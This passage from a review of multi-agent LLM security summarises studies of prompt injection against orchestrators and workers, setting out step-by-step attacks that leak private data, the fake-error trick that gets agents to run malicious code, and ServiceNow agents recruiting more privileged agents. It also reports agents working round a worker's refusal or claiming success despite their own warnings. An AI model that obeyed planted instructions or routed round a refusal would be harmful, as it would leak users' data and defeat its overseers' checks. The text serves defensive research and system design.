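*PEAR* also includes 120 attack tasks, split equally among harmful actions, leaks of private data, and requests that waste computing resources. When the user simply asked for the harmful actions and leaks, the GPT and Gemini systems carried out between 69% and 93% of them. Dong and colleagues report that systems that were better at ordinary tasks were also easier to attack. But they tested only three pairs of models in each family, and many of the differences are within the margin of error.

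To compare the two roles, they combined the harmful and privacy attacks with ordinary user tasks, which made 1,680 combinations. They inserted each attack at one of three points in the exchange between the agents. The GPT system used GPT-5-mini as the planner and GPT-5-nano as the executor, while the Gemini system used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both.

| Where the attack went | Agent that reads it | Harmful actions, GPT | Harmful actions, Gemini | Privacy leaks, GPT |
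|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's first input | Planner | 82.0% | 88.6% | 72.7% |
| Planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% | 85.4% | 52.9% |
| Executor's report to the planner | Planner | 76.1% | 77.9% | 57.4% |

Attacks on the planner's first input succeeded most often in every case. They caused privacy leaks from the Gemini system 78.5% of the time. For harmful actions, their success rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of attacks on the executor's instructions in the GPT system, but only 3 points higher in the Gemini system.

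Dong and colleagues count an attack on the executor's report as an attack on the executor, although the planner is the agent that reads the report. An instruction planted in an invoice assistant would often reach the orchestrator through such a report. Attacking the report worked better than attacking the executor's instructions in the GPT system, but worse for harmful actions in the Gemini system. Malicious text is therefore not always more dangerous when the planner reads it.

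They also inserted attacks into each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Corrupting the GPT planner's prompt led to harmful actions in 84.4% of attempts, compared with 70.9% for the executor's prompt. The Gemini system leaked private data in 76.8% of attempts through the planner's prompt and 63.2% through the executor's. But it took harmful actions at nearly the same rate through either prompt, 85.20% for the planner's and 85.18% for the executor's.

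These attackers could edit a system prompt or the messages between agents, which a supplier who sends an invoice can't do. The attack wording also differed between the GPT and Gemini systems, so the rates don't show which family is safer. The planner's only tool reads data, so the executor carried out every harmful payment and message, even when the attacker had misled only the planner.

### A robust orchestrator over weak workers

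*PEAR* suggests that a company should protect its planner first. *OMNI-LEAK*, from February 2026, supports protecting the executors first. Its orchestrator directs a database agent and a mail agent but can't access the database or the mail server directly. The attacker can add text to a public table of employee data but can't read a private table of social security numbers.

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a public field meant for the name of a department.
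2. A user who may see the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
3. The database agent reads the hidden instruction while looking up the answer, and collects the numbers from the private table.
4. The database agent reports the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to email them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the mail agent, which sends the email.

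The researchers ran this 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025, using the same model for all three roles in each run. They tested every combination of ten attacks in two versions, five questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times. They counted an attack as successful only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked about once in 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

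Rare leaks can still matter in a busy company. If 100 employees each asked one question a day and one question in 500 caused a leak, the company would have a leak about every five days.

The researchers then mixed the most resistant model with the most vulnerable one.

| Orchestrator | Both workers | How often the system leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Once in 4 to 9 questions |
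| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Once in 6 to 16 questions |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Never in four of six settings; once in 84 and once in 250 questions in the other two |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |

Replacing the weak workers nearly stopped the leaks, while replacing the weak orchestrator only made them somewhat rarer. *OMNI-LEAK* attributes this difference to the database agent's report, in which GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction in wording that hid its purpose. Claude often recognised the planted text as suspicious when it read the original, but as the orchestrator it received only the paraphrase.

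A leak needs three agents to fail in turn, so its probability is

L = d × o × m,

where d is the chance that the database agent follows the planted instruction, o is the chance that the orchestrator then acts on the report, and m is the chance that the mail agent sends the data. Since d and m can't be greater than 1, o must be at least as large as L. With GPT-4.1-mini as both workers, L was between about 6% and 17%. Claude therefore acted on the disguised request at least that often, although it never leaked anything when it also filled the workers' roles.

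The researchers replaced both workers together, so it is unclear which one provided the protection in the reverse pairing. Claude may have ignored the instruction as the database agent, or it may have refused to send the numbers as the mail agent.

They also tested whether a worker is safer under an orchestrator than alone. They removed the mail agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table. On the largest database, GPT-4.1-mini leaked once in 42 questions as a lone database agent and once in 13 with an orchestrator. GPT-4.1 went from once in 167 to once in 63. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked alone, but with an orchestrator it leaked once in 78 questions on the smallest database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less often with an orchestrator, and o4-mini showed no consistent pattern.

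Adding an agent that reads the worker's report therefore does not necessarily add a check. One possible reason is the "boundary laundering" that Peters-Gill and colleagues described, in which a worker trusts a planted request because the orchestrator repeated it.

### Where the attack enters

Dong and colleagues moved the attack from one agent to another and kept the models fixed, while *OMNI-LEAK* kept the attack in the database and changed the models. Their results are compatible if the agent that reads the planted text first matters most. That agent sees the original wording, so it has the best chance of recognising an attack. If it fails, the next agent gets a request that appears to come from a fellow agent.

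In *PEAR*'s most successful attacks, the planner was the first agent to read the malicious text, while in *OMNI-LEAK* it was the database agent. *PEAR* also doesn't test the effect of paraphrasing that text, because Dong and colleagues added it to the executor's finished report, so the planner read the original words.

The invoice assistant is exposed in both ways. When an employee uploads an invoice, the orchestrator reads it first, so a robust model in that role would help. But a supplier might also plant an instruction in a record that the ledger agent looks up later, such as the notes on an order. The ledger agent would then read it first, and using a robust model only for the orchestrator would leave the ledger agent unprotected. Limiting the ledger agent's reports to fixed fields, as with Del Rosario and colleagues' quarantined model, would stop it from passing the instruction on.

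### Misleading descriptions of workers

An attacker can also distort a plan before the user has asked for anything. An orchestrator chooses a worker by reading a short description of each one, and companies can add workers from outside suppliers, who write those workers' descriptions. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when one description contains misleading advice.

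Their system had a planner and seven workers, including one for searching the web, one for running code and one for managing a database. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that involve web pages, documents, images and audio. They added text to the database worker's description, but kept the worker itself harmless and didn't change the users' requests or the other six descriptions. All agents in the main test used DeepSeek-V3.2.

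| What the attacker wanted the planner to do | Change in the plans | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 84.3% |
| Avoid the web worker | Web worker's participation fell from 60.4% to 3.8% | 37.3% |
| Add unnecessary checks | Steps devoted to checking rose from 4.7% to 48.5% | 56.9% |
| Demand exhaustive work | Excessive instructions rose from 39.6% to 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Split tasks into tiny steps | Steps per task rose from 2.0 to 6.3 | 68.6% |
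| Put everything in one step | Steps per task fell from 2.0 to 1.0 | 72.5% |

The largest fall came from steering the planner away from the web worker. The percentages correspond to 43 of 51 tasks without the attack and 19 with it. In one example, the planner assigned fact-finding to a general reasoning worker. The database worker, whose description had caused the change, didn't appear in the plan. With so few tasks, the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

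In the worst attack, the system stopped searching the web and therefore processed 87% less text. A company that watched only its costs could mistake this for an improvement. Unnecessary checks more than doubled the text processed and still lowered the completion rate, so adding checks doesn't help if the planner puts them in the wrong places.

Yu and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with six different planner models. The plans changed in the intended direction every time, though by different amounts. The attacks also worked on OWL, another system with a central planner, where steering the planner away from the web worker cut completion from 68.6% to 46.0%.

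Malicious advice of this kind is hard to spot because ordinary descriptions are loosely written. Yu and colleagues examined 32,000 descriptions from three public agent marketplaces. On each marketplace, at least 23% of descriptions contained material beyond the agent's function, inputs, outputs and limits on its use. Some made unlimited claims about the agent's abilities, and some addressed the planner directly.

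Their defence, DescGuard, uses language models to rewrite a new worker's description to include only those four kinds of information about the worker. With DescGuard, completion returned to 84.3% under the attack on the web worker's role and to 82.4% under the demand for exhaustive work. Without any attack, DescGuard lowered completion from 84.3% to 82.4%, or by one task. DescGuard can't verify a worker's claims about its abilities, and an attacker who has studied it could try to manipulate the models that rewrite the descriptions.

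These attacks caused failures and wasted effort rather than theft, and the workers followed the plans they received. A similar attack on the invoice assistant could do more serious harm. If a new currency-conversion worker's description included a claim that the ledger agent was unreliable, the orchestrator might order a payment without checking the invoice against the ledger. A payment gate like Jing's, with its own access to the order, would still catch a mismatch.

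### Mistakes without an attacker

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of agents fail when nobody is attacking them. They examined 150 records of agents at work and developed MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They then assembled more than 1,600 labelled records from seven agent frameworks.

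MAST identifies what went wrong, but not always which agent was at fault. A vague instruction, for instance, may come from the orchestrator or from the developer who wrote its prompt. The classification also depends on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's failure types (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

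*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the instructions of the agent that receives the task, then measured what share of the other agents adopted it. In systems where agents work in a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. The paper's mathematical model predicts that an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error as more of its neighbours repeat it. For example, if each mistaken neighbour has an independent 30% chance of passing the error on, an agent with one such neighbour has a 30% chance of adopting it, while an agent with three has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

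In the invoice assistant, each of the three workers is connected only to the orchestrator. A mistake by the ledger agent can affect the payment agent only through the orchestrator, while a mistake by the orchestrator can reach all three workers directly. A central orchestrator could therefore limit the spread of workers' errors and still spread its own.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for both effects. They tested six systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of text. In each system they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. In the main tests, the faulty agent was always one that carried out the task, such as a programmer.

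Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems where all the agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to an agent at the top that sees several versions of the same answer. In one of these systems, a judge compares the arguments of two debaters. The invoice assistant has a hierarchy but lacks this protection, because only the ledger agent reads the ledger. If it reports the wrong sum, the orchestrator has no second report to compare.

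In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared faulty task-givers with faulty workers. In Camel, programming accuracy was 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Both results suggest that a faulty task-giver does more harm, but the gaps amount to only about seven or eight of the 164 problems, and neither system is one of the hierarchies.

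They also found that agents may trust a statement about some work more than the work itself. In one example, a system noticed a bug in some code, but accepted the same code after someone added a comment that the bug had been fixed. This tactic could mislead all six systems. An orchestrator that reads only its workers' reports is in a similar position, since it may never see the ledger entry or payment that a report describes.

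### How much central coordination helps

Central coordination seems to reduce the spread of errors, but the best-known figures for this are easy to misread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system simply joins together, agents that debate, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of orchestration and debate. The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025.

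They report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times, agents that debate 7.8 times, and agents in the mixed arrangement 5.1 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the agents' records. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

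Kim and colleagues also give a simpler measure,

A = share of tasks the team fails ÷ share of tasks a single agent fails.

On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks and independent teams completed 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%. For independent teams, A is the ratio of these failure rates, 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or about 1.18. Across the team arrangements, A was roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, such as efficiency, the larger measure of error amplification had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

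Whether an orchestrator helped depended much more on the task. In financial research, where agents can study different sources at the same time, agents under an orchestrator completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. But debating agents without an orchestrator did almost as well, at 60.9%. In a game that required a sequence of dependent steps, the orchestrator cut completion from 56.8% to 28.2%. Paying an invoice is closer to the game, because the payment depends on what is in the ledger. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, so any benefit from the orchestrator came from coordination, not extra access.

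### Whether newer models change the picture

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that newer models are better at resisting planted instructions when the attacks are fixed. The high attack rates in *PEAR* and *OMNI-LEAK* are therefore poor estimates for a system built on current models, although more adaptive attacks might still succeed.

Ordinary mistakes may be harder to eliminate. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models completed more tasks in every arrangement. But *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach almost complete agreement and rarely correct each other, while small models remain more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive reasons for their conclusions, which makes other agents more likely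 to defer. A better orchestrator would probably misread fewer invoices, but its workers might be less likely to object when it misread one.

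## Does removing an orchestrator's tools remove its power?

The planner in *PEAR* and the orchestrator in *OMNI-LEAK* took part in successful attacks, although neither had a tool that could change anything or send data out. Their power came from the workers they directed. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published *AuthorityLens*, which measures realised authority by identifying who must take part before something can happen.

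### How AuthorityLens measures authority

The method starts with a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. An outcome is the final result, whichever tool or command produces it. In the bank example from the same paper, the outcome is compensation arriving in the client's account, and requesting or approving the payment is only a step toward it.

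For each outcome, the analyst looks for groups of participants that could bring it about without anyone else's help. A participant can be a person or a language model, provided it has its own permissions and the system can tell its actions from those of others. A group is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if it can produce the outcome but couldn't if any member left. A case handler who can pay clients directly is a coalition of one, while a handler who needs a reviewer's approval forms a coalition with the reviewer. Adding a receptionist to either group would make it no longer minimal, since the group can pay the client without the receptionist.

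Agents may come and go while a system runs, so the analyst collects coalitions from every state that the settings allow. Let X be the list of outcomes, H(x) the collection of minimal sufficient coalitions for outcome x, and R the outcomes that have at least one coalition. The smallest number of participants that can produce x is

m(x) = min |S|, over all coalitions S in H(x).

Chen and colleagues define three measures:

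System Authority = |R| ÷ |X|

Authority Separation = (sum of m(x) over every x in R) ÷ |R|

Principal Authority of p = (sum of 1 ÷ d(p, x) over every x in X) ÷ |X|

Here p is one participant, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest coalition in H(x) that includes p. If no coalition in H(x) includes p, outcome x adds nothing to the sum.

System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can produce, and Authority Separation is the average number of participants it takes to produce one. Principal Authority gives a participant a score of 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. Participants' scores don't have to add up to 1, because two agents may each be able to produce the same outcome alone.

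### Three coding agents in thirteen configurations

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes involving files, networks, accounts, databases and software releases, then examined 13 configurations by reading source code and running experiments with made-up data and credentials. The table shows eight of the configurations.

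| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Authority Separation | Main agent's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user for approval | 597 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
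| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 1.09 | 0.121 |

OpenCode's Plan mode is close to what designers of a weak orchestrator intend. Because the mode is meant for planning, the main agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool. But it keeps a command shell, which can also change files, and it can delegate to workers that have the editing tool. Plan mode can therefore produce the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and each outcome requires only one agent acting alone.

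Gemini's Plan mode has a similar purpose but a very different effect. It removes the shell itself, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Removing a tool reduces an agent's power if the agent has no other way to get the same result.

Codex's Full Access mode has a misleading name, because it makes only two more outcomes possible than the mode that asks for approval. Its main effect is to let the main agent produce all 599 outcomes without the user. In the approval mode, the agent can produce 318 of them alone (53%) and needs the user for another 279, so its score is (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599, or 0.764.

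Chen and colleagues also found ways around some of the approval rules. Codex and OpenCode inspect certain commands before running them, but an agent could run the same commands through a path that the inspection didn't cover. In Codex, the agent could delete files inside the project folder without going through the reviewer, but a sandbox still blocked deletions outside it. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the folder without asking the user. This agrees with Jing's finding that a sandbox stopped many disguised attacks that a check on commands let through. Chen and colleagues reported the problems privately to both developers in September 2026 and left the full method out of the paper.

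### Replication and separation

A new agent can affect authority in two ways. Under *replication*, it can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone, which leaves the existing agent's score unchanged. Under *separation*, the existing agent can no longer act without the new one, which lowers the existing agent's score.

In Codex, each worker inherits the main agent's permissions and its score of 0.764. OpenCode gives even Explore, a worker whose job is to look through code, the same authority as its main agent. Explore can produce all 537 outcomes by itself, so its power can't be inferred from its role. Gemini's workers differ more from one another. Its Generalist matches the main agent in most modes, its Investigator can only read and scores 0.115, and its help agent can't produce any of the outcomes.

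Gemini's Model Review is an example of separation. In Yolo mode, where the user has to confirm only seven outcomes, the review puts a second language model between the main agent and almost everything it does. This lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer a score of 0.450, while the system can still do everything it could before. In Default mode, where the user already has to confirm most outcomes, the review raises the average number of participants from 1.86 to 2.84.

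One agent can be involved in both effects. In one Codex mode, a model called the Guardian replaces the user as reviewer. The main agent needs the Guardian for 279 outcomes, but the Guardian can also produce 134 outcomes on its own. A company that added the Guardian only as a check would also be adding another agent with the power to act.

Adding a second payment agent with its own bank access to the invoice assistant would be replication. The company would pay its bills faster, but an attacker would have two agents to try instead of one. Having the bank require an approver's agreement before each transfer would be separation.

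### The invoice assistant's scores

Suppose first that the invoice assistant's orchestrator holds every tool and has no workers. It can produce all three outcomes alone (reading the ledger, paying a supplier and sending ledger data outside), so Authority Separation and the orchestrator's Principal Authority are both 1.

Now suppose the orchestrator has no tools and only passes messages between the three workers. Assume too that the workers can use their tools unprompted, so the payment agent can pay without waiting for an order.

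| Outcome | Smallest coalition | Size | Orchestrator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | Ledger agent | 1 | 0 |
| Pay a supplier | Payment agent | 1 | 0 |
| Send ledger data outside | Ledger agent, orchestrator, mail agent | 3 | 1/3 |

Authority Separation is (1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3, or 1.67. The orchestrator's Principal Authority is (0 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the ledger agent and 0.33 for the payment agent. System Authority is 1 in both designs because each can produce all three outcomes.

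The orchestrator's score has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but this doesn't show that minimal authority has succeeded. When the orchestrator follows the hidden request in the paper supplier's invoice, three agents must take part, but only the orchestrator decides anything. AuthorityLens still counts all three, because it counts every agent that must take part in an outcome, even if the other two would never refuse.

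The scores also depend heavily on the assumption about unprompted workers. If each worker runs only when the orchestrator calls it, reading the ledger and paying a supplier each take two participants. Separation rises to 2.33 and the orchestrator's score to 0.44. The system now looks better divided, although no coalition can act without the orchestrator. If the ledger and mail agents could act unprompted and write to each other directly, they could leak the data without the orchestrator. Its score would then be zero, even if both agents would still follow its orders.

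Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the measures. They cover what could happen, not how likely or harmful it is, and they weight every outcome equally. A reviewer counts as a separate participant even if it is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews. The analyst may also miss a route, in which case System Authority is higher than the reported figure and the number of participants needed may be lower.

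It also helps a company worried about attackers to count how many agents an outsider would have to mislead. Zhu and colleagues' authority cut is a similar measure for signatures. In an assistant with obedient workers, misleading one agent is enough for any of the three outcomes, whether or not the orchestrator has tools. Only a worker that can refuse, such as a payment agent that checks the order itself, raises that number.

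### What developers teach models about orders from other agents

Whether a worker refuses depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat an orchestrator's messages. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes operators, the companies and individuals who build products with Claude, from the users of those products. Under this document, when one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as an operator or a user, or both, for each of them.

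An orchestrator with an operator's standing has considerable power. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of a manager or employer it trusts, though not unconditionally. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. It should refuse anything seriously unethical. It should trust users' messages somewhat less than an operator's.

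Workers take instructions from the orchestrator, but Anthropic wants the orchestrator to treat the output they return as a "conversational input", the same category as a document or a search result. If that output contains instructions, the orchestrator should consider them as information but has no duty to follow them.

The upward rule would have stopped the leak in *OMNI-LEAK* if the orchestrator had followed it. The downward rule offers less protection once the orchestrator has been fooled. Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay £1,000 to an account number copied from a forged invoice. The payment agent's job is to pay bills, the sum is ordinary, and the order comes from something like an employer. Nothing in the message would give a well-trained worker a reason to refuse. This is the "boundary laundering" that Peters-Gill and colleagues described.

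The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, which isn't proof of how the models act. Anthropic says on the document's web page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is built around a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* put more emphasis on judgement where instructions don't cover a case, as long as the model remains faithful to human intent and oversight. A payment agent trained this way would have grounds to question an order that the employee couldn't have wanted. But in a hierarchy, the payment agent often knows the employee's wishes only through the orchestrator.

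In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A plausible order from a misled orchestrator is one such case.

### Workers that steer the orchestrator

Developers can also enforce the upward rule with ordinary software instead of relying on training. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) does this when a plan fails and the orchestrator has to revise it. The orchestrator then needs the worker to report what went wrong, and a malicious worker can use that report to ask for new steps. In one example, a programming agent reports a failure and advises the planner to run a script that an attacker has planted.

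Kaer limits what the worker can say.

1. The user submits a task together with a list of the capabilities that the system may use for it.
2. A language model writes a short plan, and software checks the plan against the user's list and the company's rules about which agents may receive which results.
3. A worker that can't finish its step picks a reason from a fixed list of failures. No other text from that worker reaches the planner.
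4. The planner repairs the unfinished part of the plan with operations from another fixed list.
5. The software checks the new plan in the same way as the first, and a gateway blocks any tool that the current step doesn't include.

Mallick and colleagues compared Kaer with Magentic-One, an orchestrated system without special defences, and with ControlValve, which fixes in advance which agents may run and communicate. They used two current OpenAI models.

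| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Ordinary tasks completed, Sol | Ordinary tasks completed, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | | |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |

Even with 2026 models, the undefended orchestrator let through more than half of the attacks. Most of the attacks that got past Kaer came through the results of steps that a worker claimed to have finished, because Kaer restricts only reports of failure. When the researchers added a language model to check those results, the share of attacks blocked rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both models.

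Kaer assumes the orchestrator and the user's task are trustworthy and that the danger comes from the workers. Its approach would help the invoice assistant against a compromised ledger agent, but not when the hidden text is in an invoice the employee uploaded with the request.

### Refusals that didn't stop the system

If a worker refuses a dangerous order, the orchestrator may get the same result from another agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports this happening in laboratory tests of the agent frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The tests attacked no live service and used models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5).

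The attack hides a fake error message in a file or web page. According to the message, the file can't be read until it has been run as a program. The worker that opened the file reports the error to the orchestrator. To resolve it, the orchestrator tells a different worker to run the file, and the program gives the attacker control of the computer. The attack works even if the first worker can't run programs and the second never reads the fake error, because the orchestrator acts on the first worker's report by instructing the second.

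GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when a user openly asked it to, and it refused outright in 72% of those trials. In the web version of the attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework. Older kinds of planted instruction almost never worked on the same systems. The disguise probably explains part of the gap between direct requests and the web attack, since a request to run openly malicious code is easier to recognise than a false error message.

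Some systems carried on after an agent noticed the danger. In one AutoGen run, the programming agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it. In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that the file might be unsafe and decided to read it cautiously. It practised on a harmless file it had created, returned to the real one, and ran the malicious program. In several other runs, the programming agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

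These individual cases show why a worker's refusal may fail, but not how often systems get round one. A worker can decline its own part of a job but can't cancel the job. If other agents can do the same thing, then in AuthorityLens's terms replication has given the system a second coalition. Unless the refusal reaches all of those agents, the system works around it like any other obstacle to the user's request.

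The web attack can also succeed without a central orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen with agents that took turns in a fixed order, so no agent chose who acted next. With three of the four models, the attack succeeded more often in this arrangement than under the Magentic-One orchestrator. All these agents could see part of each other's history, which may be enough to pass the false error along.

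Triedman and colleagues suggest that a more capable orchestrator carries out a long attack more reliably. In Crew AI, they used a malicious local file to make the system send out private data. The attack succeeded in 65% of trials with GPT-4o directing GPT-4o-mini workers, compared with 23% when the two models swapped roles. But the rates were 37% with GPT-4o in every role and 42% with GPT-4o-mini in every role, so the orchestrator's ability alone doesn't explain the results.

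### Choosing whom to trust

An orchestrator without tools still chooses which worker gets a job and the permissions that go with it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with a benchmark called TrustFork. Its orchestrators can't change files themselves, so every change goes through a worker they have picked.

Each of the 1,890 tasks offers four workers. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a harmful goal, such as following instructions planted in a web page. The orchestrator sees labels that may state each worker's model, whether that model is a top or a cheaper one, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could give a worker a false label. They tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three agent programs and obtained 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the results,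 and its judgements agreed fairly well with experts' on a sample of 96 runs.

The orchestrator obtained the harmful worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the harmful response governed the system's actions rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not explain all of either increase, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues give, the group of models behind the labels also changed.

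Orchestrators also seldom took back a job they had delegated. When another worker contradicted the harmful response, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and program. Such contradictions were uncommon. Mao and colleagues counted 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which the harmful worker kept its authority after a contradiction. In many other runs, the orchestrator received no information that would have given it reason to reconsider.

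When the orchestrator had to consult all four workers, the rate at which it adopted unsafe advice fell from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. The timing of the correction made a bigger difference. Among tasks where all four workers reported and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% of those the orchestrator corrected before the first action and in 56.5% of those it corrected later.

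Proving that labels were genuine, the obvious remedy for false labels, didn't work. With the Minimax M3 model as orchestrator, proof of identity raised the harm score in all three programs, perhaps because it made the orchestrator more confident in a worker that already had a harmful goal. A genuine label shows which model a worker uses, but not whether someone has misled that worker. Hiding the labels improved most of the measures, including how often the orchestrator noticed a risk, though the harm score still rose slightly in two of the three programs.

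A company could apply this to the invoice assistant by limiting how much depends on which worker it chooses. If two workers can check an invoice but neither can pay it without a matching order, a bad choice leads to a poor report instead of a lost payment.

### Recruiting a more powerful agent

The clearest example in a commercial product comes from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share work, and a component called the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable agent when a task needs one. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni used this feature to turn a harmless request into a data leak.

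1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user opened a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. The instruction asked for the text of a private ticket, and suggested finding another agent if the reader couldn't do the job alone.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets.
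3. The agent followed the hidden instruction and recruited a second agent, which could read and change records.
4. The second agent copied the private text into the new ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it.

The agents had the administrator's permissions because, by default, they run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records outside the system.

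An audit of the first agent's tools would have found little to worry about. Its power came from being able to use other agents, which the default settings made easy: agents that a company publishes in the same place automatically join one team and become visible to each other. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025) quoted Costello calling the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

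Costello demonstrated this attack on agents and users set up for the purpose, and AppOmni doesn't describe any criminal using it against a real company. AppOmni also sells a product that watches for such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the steps are specific, and ServiceNow didn't dispute that the agents behaved this way.

AppOmni recommends two changes that closely match the ways Chen and colleagues say a control can affect authority. The first is to run powerful tools in supervised mode, where a user must approve each action, which adds a participant to the coalition. The second is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task, which removes routes between the teams. For the invoice assistant, separating the ledger agent from the mail agent would prevent the leak of open accounts, but the assistant could no longer tell suppliers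 which invoices the company has paid.

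## What narrow permissions cost in completed work and human attention

Almost any restriction on the invoice assistant also blocks some work the company wants done. Jing's full system refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, and giving each agent CaMeL roughly halved the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed. Broad permissions avoid these losses but leave agents with authority that the current job doesn't need and that an attacker can use.

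*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* illustrates the trade-off with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. One common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and lets it use them in every project the user can open. An attacker could plant an instruction in a public project that makes the assistant use this extra access to publish the user's private code. A token that could only read the one project would prevent that, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a bug, which requires write access.

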